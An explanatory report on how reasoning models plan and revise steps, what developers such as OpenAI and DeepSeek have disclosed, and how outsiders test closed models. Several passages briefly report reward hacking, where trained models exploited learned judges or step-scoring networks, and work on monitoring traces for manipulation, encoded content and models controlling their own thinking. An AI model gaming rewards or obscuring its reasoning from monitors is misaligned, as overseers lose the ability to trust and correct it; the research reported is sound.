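# How reasoning models plan and revise their steps, and how outsiders work out what is hidden

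## What a reasoning model does and which parts of it can be seen

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write intermediate steps before it answers. The text of those steps is the reasoning trace, which many papers call the chain of thought. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples of such models. Developers publish only part of how they build these models, and they often hide the trace from users, who see a summary or only the answer. The model's internal computation is even harder to observe. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on it in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* and wrote that these models largely remain "black boxes".

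People make confident claims about how reasoning models plan and correct themselves. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know roughly how the model produces text and which parts of that process the person making the claim could observe.

### One token per forward pass

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network is a forward pass, and it produces one token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens in between for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The network first turns each token of the input into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to a token's list: an attention update, which brings in information from the lists of earlier tokens,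 and a feed-forward update, which the network computes from that token's list alone. The list for a given token at a given layer is an activation, or internal state. If h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update.

After the last layer, L, the network converts the final activation of the last token into a score for every token in its vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

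probability of each next token = softmax(W · LN(h(L))).

Here LN rescales the list, W is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software running the model picks a token from this distribution, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce different traces.

The software then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, treat this loop as one long computation with a readable token between each run of the network and the next. Within the network, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that a result computed in a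 late layer can therefore get back to the early layers only as a written token. This makes the trace the model's working memory as well as ordinary text.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how much depends on this memory. They trained small transformers to combine a sequence of operations in which the order matters, with 60 possible results. Without a written trace, a network with two layers kept track of roughly the first 8 operations, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. Networks that wrote down the running result after each operation solved every length tested, up to 128 operations. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, which is chance.

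They also tried this on existing reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. After each model wrote its full trace, the researchers replaced the trace with filler and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems, so they can do some of the work in the passes that produce the answer.

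A single pass has ample room for steps that the model doesn't write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the elementary operations that could follow one another between two written tokens in Google's Gemma 3 models. At the longest input, their upper bound is 4,490 for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. These figures are limits on what the design permits, and we can't tell much from them about how much reasoning the models actually do between tokens.

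### From base model to reasoning model

Training a reasoning model starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text through pretraining but has not yet been trained to reason or follow instructions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training process for one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. A shorter stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens with more mathematics and code, and the developers deliberately included some reasoning traces. A further stage on long documents produced the base model. To turn it into a reasoning model, the developers trained it to imitate worked examples with long traces, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

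That last method needs questions whose answers a program can verify. The model writes its own attempt at a question, and a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. In the simple version that *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, the reward is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they do not, so the average reward is the share of attempts that end in the right answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded attempts more likely.

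Mathematics and code suit the method well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with the older practice of training a second model to predict which responses people prefer, and gives automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models. According to Hu and colleagues, imitation followed by reinforcement learning became the dominant recipe after DeepSeek-R1. The Olmo developers also released models trained with one variant, RL-Zero, which skips imitation and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

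*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the method, in its basic form, as reinforcing any trace that yields a correct answer. A trace with a false step and a correct ending therefore earns the same reward of 1 as a flawless one. Korbak and colleagues compare the trace during this stage to the model's activations, since training shapes both only through their contribution to the final result. Traces are readable largely because the model was pretrained on human writing. If a developer also rewards style or valid steps, training shapes the trace directly.

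The same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, with no separate component for reasoning. The programmer Ronacher (2026) shows this in *What Is Reasoning* with GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The model writes a special marker, then its working, then another marker, then the answer, and the surrounding software sends the working to a separate stream. The model learns to keep the two apart in training, and this can fail. Ronacher mentions older models which, with reasoning switched off, wrote their working into a command-line tool instead. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss release, the user turns reasoning on or off with a setting in the request, and the same model is used either way.

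### A small example, line by line

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains reasoning traces with the problem of finding two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. A model might write the following.

1. I need two numbers with sum 10 and product 21.
2. Try 5 and 5.
3. The sum is 10. The product is 25.
4. Wait, that is too large.
5. Try 3 and 7.
6. The sum is 10 and the product is 21.
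7. The answer is 3 and 7.

In line 1, the model copies the two conditions into its working, where every later pass can read them. In line 2, it proposes a pair. In line 3, it checks the pair and writes down "25", so no later pass has to multiply 5 by 5 again. Line 4 is an example of backtracking, a step in which the model withdraws or reopens something it wrote earlier. The model makes a new proposal in line 5, checks it in line 6, and gives the answer in line 7.

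The model may have done all its planning and revision in the text, by guessing, writing down the consequence, detecting the mismatch and guessing again. But nothing between lines 4 and 5 explains why it chose 3 and 7 over, say, 4 and 6. Algebra would give that pair. Two numbers that add up to 10 can be written as 5 − d and 5 + d, and their product is 25 − d². For a product of 21, d² must be 4, so d is 2 and the numbers are 3 and 7. The network might compute something equivalent inside the passes that produce line 5, or it might equally retrieve 3 × 7 = 21 as a familiar fact.

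The activations may even have represented 3 and 7 already during line 2, and the model may have written "5 and 5" because worked solutions often begin with a failed attempt. If this unwritten representation of a later step also shaped the text leading up to it, that would be latent planning. The seven lines would look the same with or without latent planning. Raschka says more generally that a trace is not guaranteed to describe faithfully everything that happens inside the model.

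The "wait" in line 4 raises the same difficulty. It seems to mark the moment the model noticed its mistake, and the mismatch between 25 and 21 may well have produced it, but it may also be a habit. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the published training stages of Olmo 3. The model wrote it about 0.04 times per thousand tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after midtraining, the stage whose data included reasoning traces.

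Kou and colleagues then tested what "wait" signals. They copied partial solutions, planted one arithmetic error in each copy, and let the model continue both the original and the copy. In the version of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, "wait" appeared within two sentences after 73.7% of the partial solutions with an error and 25.4% of those without one.

So "wait" is some evidence of an error, though weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one step in ten contains an error. Out of 1,000 steps, "wait" would follow about 74 of the 100 faulty ones and about 229 of the 900 sound ones, so only about a quarter of the "waits" would come after a real error. The rates vary between versions of a model (for the base model, "wait" followed 47.1% of faulty steps and 19.9% of sound ones). The test also covered only planted arithmetic errors, whereas line 2 of the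 example is a failed guess. A model can also revise a step without writing "wait".

### What an investigator can reach

Careful reading is not enough to decide between these explanations, and how much more an investigator needs depends on their access to the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that access determines what evidence an investigator can collect, what they can conclude, and how confidently. In their example, three parties examine the same faulty financial assistant. The company that made the model can test whether poisoned training data caused the fault, while a regulator who sees only inputs and outputs has to infer the cause from those.

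These levels are commonly called black-box, grey-box and white-box, but definitions of "grey-box" differ. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to logs and prompts without the model's internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use it for limited access to those internals, such as activations or token probabilities. They also treat information about the model as separate from access to the model. For questions about reasoning, it is clearer to state what access and information the investigator has.

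| What the investigator has | Kind of question it can answer | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as technical reports and manuals | How did the developer train the model, and what does it show to users? | Did training reward the steps, or only the answer 3 and 7? |
| The public interface | How do the answer, its length and any summary change with the question? | Does the model still succeed with larger numbers, or when told to answer at once? |
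| The full trace | Which steps did the model write, and which of them affect what follows? | Does "wait" disappear if someone changes 25 to 21 in line 3? |
| The weights (the model's parameters) | What do the activations represent, and what happens if someone alters them? | Do the activations at line 2 already represent 3 and 7? |

A summary does not count as the full trace, because someone or something has already left parts of it out. An investigator who can read a trace may also not be able to edit it, and the edit in the table works only if the investigator can make the model continue from the altered text.

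Real cases are less tidy than the table, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun say of their own levels. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, an investigator usually has the weights but knows very little about the training data. Ettinger and colleagues note that the developers of one such model, Qwen 3 32B, did not release its base model, which rules out a direct comparison of the model before and after post-training. Olmo 3, Apertus 1.5 and the model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) are fully open releases that include saved copies from successive stages of training, so outsiders can investigate when a behaviour first appeared.

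Outsiders can see much less of the best-known commercial models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Outsiders therefore do most of their work on activations with open-weight models, and they need separate evidence to apply a result to a closed model.

### Four grades of claim

Because access differs so much, two claims about a model can sound equally firm but rest on very different evidence. This report therefore sorts claims into four grades according to the evidence for them.

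A claim is documented if the developer has published it. For example, it is documented that Olmo 3's midtraining data include reasoning traces, and anyone can check this because the data are public. A claim is reported if it comes from the press or an unnamed source. For example, the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passes text through some of its layers repeatedly. Raschka thinks this is likely but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it.

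An inferred claim is a conclusion from tests, such as the finding by Kou and colleagues that "wait" follows errors more often than sound steps. An assumed claim has no such support. For example, Ronacher writes that for closed models "presumably a simple model redacts and summarizes" the trace. This is a reasonable guess, and Ronacher presents it as one.

The grades describe where a claim comes from, and a higher grade does not make a claim true. A developer's document can be incomplete or out of date, and Charnock and colleagues observe that outside evaluators often cannot verify the information they receive. A careful test can deserve more trust than a vague sentence in a technical report.

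One statement can also mix grades. An example is "The model noticed that 25 was wrong and went back." Any reader of the trace can see that the model wrote "wait" and then tried another pair. But we are only assuming that it wrote "wait" because 25 didn't match 21, until someone changes the 25 and looks at what the model writes next.

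## What developers have disclosed, and how to tell it from assumption

Most claims about how a commercial reasoning model works go back to a few sentences from its developer, and people often add detail when they repeat what the developer said. A reader can grade such a claim in three steps.

1. **Find the first-hand document.** This is usually a launch post, a technical report, product documentation or a system card, which is the account of safety testing that many developers publish with a model. If only the press makes the claim, as with Semafor's *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026), the grade is "reported". Check the version too. OpenAI revised its system card for GPT-6 Astra on three dates in the month it came out.
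2. **Decide what kind of statement it is.** A training method is what the developer did to the model. A measured behaviour is what the model did in a test. An internal mechanism is the computation that produced the behaviour.
3. **Ask who outside the company could check it.** Anyone with an account can test some behaviours. Checking a training method takes training records or a repeat of the training, and checking a mechanism takes access to the activations.

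A developer's disclosure documents only what the developer said. If a company writes that it rewarded correct answers, readers can treat that part of the training method as documented. The conclusion that the model therefore contains an error detector is a claim about the model's internal mechanism, and it needs separate evidence.

### OpenAI's short account of training

OpenAI introduced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. The post describes the training method in one sentence, as a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that teaches the model to "think productively using its chain of thought". OpenAI reported that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. According to the post, o1 also learns to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when one isn't working. OpenAI didn't name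 the algorithm, the reward or the training questions, and the description in its *o1 system card* (2024) is just as general.

The sentence about correcting mistakes could describe o1's behaviour, meaning that its traces contain backtracking, or its mechanism, meaning that something inside the network detects errors. Readers could see backtracking in the examples that OpenAI published with the launch, but the post contains no evidence of an internal error detector. Readers of *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, disagreed about how much to infer from such sentences. One warned against drawing strong conclusions from isolated lines in a marketing post. Someone replied that the example traces suggested more than hype, even if OpenAI had picked the best ones.

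In the post, OpenAI also explains why it hides the traces. It wanted to be able to monitor them, for example to catch a model manipulating a user. It reasoned that this works only if the model writes freely, so it would not train the trace to follow company policy or please users. It also did not want to show users a trace that had not been trained in this way. OpenAI therefore displayed a summary written by a model, and listed user experience and competitive advantage among the factors it had weighed.

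Two years later, OpenAI's chief scientist ranked these reasons in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI hid o1-preview's traces mainly to protect them from supervision pressure in the long term, and secondarily to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the traces. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI hides the traces, but they must rely on the company's account of how it ranked its reasons.

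OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is no more specific about training. OpenAI writes that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes, but it names no mechanism for any of the three. The same passage appears word for word in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card, and OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini opens its training section in nearly the same way, so the passage can't explain how Astra differs from those models. The Astra card has far more on behaviour, including a finding that Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

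### DeepSeek's published recipe

The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed much more. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no imitation stage. The training summed two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward came from an automatic check of the final answer or, for code, from a set of tests. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge reasoning tasks, because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges, a problem known as reward hacking.

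The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

In the earlier problem, the model had to find two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. If it writes four traces and only the first ends in 3 and 7, the accuracy rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The first trace has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and the other three have about −0.58 each. With more correct answers in the group, the numbers change as follows.

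| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

A rare success therefore counts more than a common one. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, no reward differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The format reward also has no effect when all four traces use the tags, because it raises every reward and the mean by the same amount.

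The algorithm then makes traces with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It limits how much the model can gain from changing a trace's probability in one update, and it penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network of similar size to predict the eventual reward from each point in the text. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

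Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero on 32 questions per step and sampled 16 answers to each question. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to more than five million traces. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The advantage applies to the whole trace. If the seven-line example was the successful trace, "Try 5 and 5" receives the same +1.73 as "Wait" and "Try 3 and 7". Over millions of traces, steps that tend to come before correct answers should become more common. The formula has no term for a plan, a check or a correction, so the developers never had to specify how the model should do any of these.

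R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the second model, R1, the developers first collected thousands of examples of conversational reasoning for the model to imitate. They then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for the share of words in the target language, and this reward slightly lowered performance. After another round of imitation, they ran a second stage of reinforcement learning that used learned reward models for general questions. One reward model scored the helpfulness of the final answer alone, and another scored the safety of both the reasoning and the answer.

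DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning trace directly for language and safety. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has tried to follow a rule against supervising the reasoning process. If both accounts are accurate, a finding about the tone or openness of R1's traces may not hold for OpenAI's models.

Guo and colleagues also reported two methods that did not work for them. The first was a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a trace. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a given step was correct. Automatic labels were unreliable, and human labels would have been too slow to collect at scale. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scoring network, and retraining that network took more computation. They still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers.

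The second was Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo made famous. It builds a tree of partial solutions and chooses which to extend using a value model, a network that estimates how promising each one is. Guo and colleagues prompted their model to mark its reasoning steps so that the search could branch between them. Because text offers far more possible continuations than chess, they capped the number of extensions at each point, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train a value model accurate enough to guide the search. They concluded that tree search could improve answers when paired with a value model trained beforehand, but that improving the reasoning model through repeated rounds of search remained difficult. They cautioned that their failures don't prove either method incapable of producing a good reasoning model.

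*Nature* published a version of the paper in 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Outsiders can run the released models and try GRPO on other base models, so they can check the paper's claims much more thoroughly than OpenAI's account of o1. Guo and colleagues write that reflection and self-checking, including the widely quoted "aha moment", seemed to emerge during reinforcement learning. But they also disclose that the web pages used in pretraining contained many answers generated by OpenAI models and a good deal of written reasoning. The paper therefore doesn't establish the popular claim that reinforcement learning created these habits from nothing.

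### The message format of gpt-oss

OpenAI has disclosed more about gpt-oss, its open-weight model, than about its closed ones, because anyone who runs the model can see the text it produces. A format called Harmony uses markers to separate the model's reasoning, in the "analysis" channel, from its answer, in the "final" channel. According to Ronacher, the amount of reasoning depends on a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation. The model learned in training to write less when the prompt includes that line.

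In gpt-oss, reasoning effort is an instruction to the model, which may follow it well or badly. People often assume that effort is a property of the software that samples the text, because earlier interfaces let users set a budget in tokens. Anyone can inspect the gpt-oss format. Ronacher thinks that OpenAI's closed models have a similar setting called "juice", but this is a guess based on gpt-oss.

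### Anthropic and Google

According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, the model "determines when and how much to think". Customers can choose among five effort levels, but a request to switch thinking off returns an error. A programmer can test this description in minutes, but it doesn't explain how the network decides to think longer.

Anthropic's system cards contain more evidence. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports measuring how well the model can control the contents of its own extended thinking, Anthropic's name for the trace, and finding it among the most capable models it has tested. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, includes a test for encoded content in the trace and a chapter of analyses of the model's internals. Those analyses include large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning,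 which comes closer to mechanism than anything in the o1 announcement, but outsiders can't repeat the work without the weights. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture, training data and training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed.

Google has disclosed a different feature, a mode that follows several lines of reasoning at once. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says the model uses "parallel thinking and reinforcement learning to test multiple hypotheses at once". In *Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a fuller description from Google, which says the model generates many ideas together and can revise or combine them over time. TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025) quotes Jack Rae of Google DeepMind as saying that parallel chains "can integrate with each other".

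Deep Think is therefore documented to work in parallel, but these descriptions fit several designs. The software might run separate chains to the end and have the model read them all before answering. The chains might instead exchange results along the way, or a verifier might drop the weak ones early. Outsiders would have to investigate each design differently, and in any of them a single trace would show only part of the work.

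Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* page lists a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The two systems differ in both model version and mode, so the gap can't be attributed to parallel thinking alone.

Google's documents from October 2026 focus on other subjects. The *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) safety report gives model training less than two pages, starting on page 8, while its risk assessments run to dozens. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduces that model as strong in cybersecurity and long tasks, which is a claim about capability.

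| Model | Training method | Behaviour | Internal mechanism | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Reinforcement learning, no algorithm named | Accuracy rises with training and thinking time; example traces | None | The example traces and test scores |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | The general paragraph used for earlier models | Extensive safety and monitoring tests | None | Some behaviour, through the interface |
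| DeepSeek-R1 | Rewards, algorithm, stages and failed attempts | Scores at each stage; full traces | None | Traces and activations of the released model; the algorithm on other models |
| Anthropic Claude | Little | Control over the trace; effort settings | Some analyses of activations | The settings and some behaviour |
| Google Deep Think | Reinforcement learning with parallel thinking | Benchmark scores | A general description of chains that combine | Scores and answers |

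### The belief that o1 ran a hidden tree search

In the months after o1's release, several well-informed observers thought it searched a tree of possible reasoning steps before answering. In their view, the visible summary hid many branches, and some kind of verifier chose among them.

The belief had reasonable origins. Rumours had circulated about an OpenAI project called Q*, and Noam Brown was leading work on search at the company. The launch post then showed accuracy rising steadily with the computation spent per question. Nathan Lambert, who led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, took this to mean that OpenAI could turn the computation up or down, as a search program can by exploring more or fewer branches. He wrote in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* that o1 was "doing an online search for the user".

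In *OpenAI o1 results*, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, wrote "we can speculate" before suggesting that o1 might search or backtrack over its reasoning tokens. By December 2024, Willison was quoting an account that said, without such a caveat, that o3, o1's successor, searched through possible chains of thought. The argument was that only such a search could explain why one puzzle might take tens of millions of tokens and cost thousands of dollars.

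OpenAI's staff suggested otherwise. A reader commenting on Lambert's later article recalled that they had called o1 a model and not a system. *o1 a technical primer* quotes Brown as saying that the team had been working out how to enable behaviours such as backtracking and that o1 was "just figuring [it] out on its own". A forum post titled *o3* quotes OpenAI as saying that o3 came from "further scaling up RL beyond o1". In *o1 tutorial*, the computer scientist Sasha Rush listed among the working assumptions that o1 is a single language model with one coherent chain of thought.

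Lambert changed his mind before the end of the year. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* shows how OpenAI's plot of accuracy against test-time compute could arise without search. When a model answers each question many times, some traces will be longer than others. A developer can group the answers by the number of tokens used and calculate the accuracy of each group. If longer traces are right more often, the curve rises, even though every answer came from one uninterrupted trace.

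In the new explanation, Lambert wrote that OpenAI "uses extensive LLM-as-a-judge feedback" on intermediate reasoning, meaning that other language models find the errors in a chain and suggest how to continue. Lambert gave no OpenAI source for this, so it is an assumption, like the search it replaced.

In January 2025, Guo and colleagues showed that a model could reach this level of performance without search. Their model, DeepSeek-R1, writes a single trace, and they report that it scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1. The similar scores don't prove that OpenAI used a similar method.

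The claim that o1 ran a tree search while answering users counts as "assumed", because the plot fits both a tree search and a single chain, and the later evidence mostly counts against search. The claim that o1 writes one chain per answer is "inferred", with support from the staff's remarks and the published traces. Whether OpenAI used search during training is a separate question. A developer could use search to find good solutions and then train a model to write them out as a single chain, so calling the finished product "a model" doesn't rule out search during training.

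Part of the confusion may come from OpenAI's own test results. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME with one answer per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. The last two scores involve choosing among many attempts, but only after the attempts are complete. OpenAI reported this selection for a benchmark and did not suggest that answers to ordinary users were chosen the same way.

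### Why a recipe does not reveal the mechanism

Even a complete training recipe wouldn't explain what the trained network computes. In the earlier example, GRPO would give the trace with "Try 3 and 7" the same advantage whether the network had recalled the pair or worked it out. The developer could keep every reward and trace from training and still not know which had happened.

Pachocki, of OpenAI, says AI is "grown more than designed", by repeating a simple optimization step with an enormous amount of computation. Researchers can discover small mechanisms within it, but its overall operation "evades a description we can fully understand". Large training runs are experiments, and their results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

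Researchers still disagree about what reinforcement learning does, despite DeepSeek's openness. Hu and colleagues describe two groups that studied a kind of training whose rewards and algorithms are public. One found that a base model catches up with its reasoning version when both get enough attempts, which suggests that the training mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. The other found that the trained model produced solutions the base model had not.

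A developer's employees are the best source on what the company rewarded in training, but they don't automatically know what computation the training produced. When one of them says that a model "recognizes its mistakes", it helps to ask whether they measured something inside the network or read the traces. Anthropic had its own training records for Mythos Preview and still ran experiments on the model's activations.

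## What can be learned from a closed model through its public interface

A developer's documents rarely describe how a closed model handles a particular question, but anyone with an account can ask the question and record the result. Researchers have learned a good deal this way about which problems reasoning models solve and how many tokens they use. They have learned less about how the models solve these problems, because different internal processes can produce the same answers and token counts.

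### What a user can observe

Researchers have recovered hidden reasoning traces from closed models, as Ronacher notes, but an ordinary user sees at most a summary. The interface usually reports how many tokens the hidden trace contained. A user can also time the response and, with many models, change the effort setting.

| Observation | What it can show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
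| Answers | Which problems the model solves, and how its errors change with the problem | Memorized solutions, chance, or a limit on output length |
| Count of reasoning tokens | How much hidden text the model wrote | A wordy or terse style, repeated checking, or work done between tokens |
| Response time | How long the whole system took | Busy servers, faster hardware, or several chains running at once |
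| Effort setting | Whether a higher setting improves the answers | Changes in method as well as in length |
| Summary | Some of the subjects the trace touched on | Omissions and rewording |

Token counts are the most informative of these, but they measure text, not computation. GPT-6 Astra's traces are shorter than those of earlier models, and some people took this as a sign that it passes text through its layers repeatedly. Raschka points out that repeating layers could reduce reasoning tokens, but so could making the model larger.

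Effort settings are also easy to misread. According to Ronacher, DwarfStar, a program that runs DeepSeek's models, sets effort through the system prompt, as gpt-oss does. At maximum effort, it adds a paragraph telling the model to be very thorough and to test its logic against edge cases. To turn reasoning off, it inserts the end-of-reasoning marker before the model generates anything. Because "low" and "off" can work differently, a tester shouldn't treat them as points on the same scale.

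Outsiders can only infer that closed models also set effort with a line near the start of the prompt. One clue is that changing the effort setting makes the saved computation for earlier text unusable. A line near the start would have this effect, because the activations of every later token depend on it, but so could a number fed directly into the network.

### How to design a behavioural test

A behavioural test compares the predictions of competing explanations. Suppose an investigator gives a closed model the sum and product of two numbers and wants to know whether the model finds the numbers by trying pairs or by algebra. The investigator can vary the gap between the numbers while keeping their sum at 200 and their product at four digits.

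| Numbers | Product | Attempts needed, starting at 100 and 100 and moving outwards | Attempts needed, trying 2, 3, 4 and so on as the smaller number | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 and 101 | 9,999 | 2 | 98 | √(10,000 − 9,999) = 1 |
| 61 and 139 | 8,479 | 40 | 60 | √(10,000 − 8,479) = 39 |
| 7 and 193 | 1,351 | 94 | 6 | √(10,000 − 1,351) = 93 |

If the model writes out its attempts, the token count should rise as the gap grows with the first method and fall with the second. With algebra it should stay roughly level, though some square roots are harder than others. The investigator should record these predictions before starting, use several pairs of numbers at each gap, and keep the model version and effort setting fixed.

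A rising count would be good evidence that the model works outwards from the middle. A level count would be harder to interpret, because the model could be using algebra or could be finding the pair in its internal computation, without writing any steps.

Each question also needs many runs, because the answers vary. If a model succeeds half the time, the 95% margin of error on its measured success rate is about 31 percentage points with 10 runs, 20 with 25 runs and 7 with 200.

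An investigator can also edit a model's earlier answers in a conversation to see how its later answers change. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on a simple task, looking up numbers and adding them to a running total over many turns. Accuracy fell in later turns, either because the conversation had grown long or because it contained the model's own mistakes. The study separated these explanations by rewriting the earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. Without reasoning, models did worse at turn 100 when more of the earlier answers were wrong. They also lost some accuracy when every earlier answer was right, so both the length of the conversation and the earlier mistakes contributed to the decline.

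The reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models performed consistently even when all their earlier answers were wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern, or that the software may have helped by removing old reasoning traces from the conversation. The test didn't separate these two explanations.

### What token counts showed about o1

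An early study of o1, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), used token counts in this way. Researchers had argued in 2023 that language models keep "embers of autoregression", habits left over from learning to predict the next word, and the study tested whether o1-preview still had them.

One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whether the hidden message is an ordinary sentence or an unlikely string of words. But o1's accuracy ranged from 92% on the most probable messages to 47% on the least probable, which suggests it didn't carry out the procedure reliably. Improbable answers also lowered its accuracy in three other tasks, including reversing a list of words. In all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

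McCoy and colleagues then compared common tasks with rare versions of the same tasks. When o1 formed acronyms from the first letter of each word, its accuracy was 100%. With the second letter, its accuracy was 99.9%, but it used far more tokens. The token count therefore showed a difference in difficulty that was barely visible in the accuracy. But for three of the five pairs of tasks, o1 used almost the same number of tokens on both versions.

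The results count against the idea that o1 applied a fixed procedure equally well to any input, but they don't show where its preference for probable text came from. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the preference could arise as the model writes its trace, or from a step that chooses among several candidate chains and favours plausible answers. An outsider who sees only answers and token counts can't tell which explanation is right. The percentages were measured on a model from September 2024 and may not hold for current ones.

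### *The Illusion of Thinking* and the replies

The best-known study of this kind is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of gradually increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

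The models included o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and each was run 25 times at each puzzle size. Accuracy on every puzzle eventually fell to almost zero. Token use rose as the puzzles grew but began to fall near the point of failure, even though most runs were well below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this drop in token use as a sign of a "fundamental scaling limitation".

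Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments in *The Illusion of Thinking* had partly measured something other than reasoning. He objected that at about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 output tokens leaves room for a full Tower of Hanoi solution with 12 disks but not with 13. He also objected that models were marked as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

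Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing its 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues, responding to critics who wanted to let models use tools, said that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. Writing one may therefore reveal little about whether a model can work through the steps.

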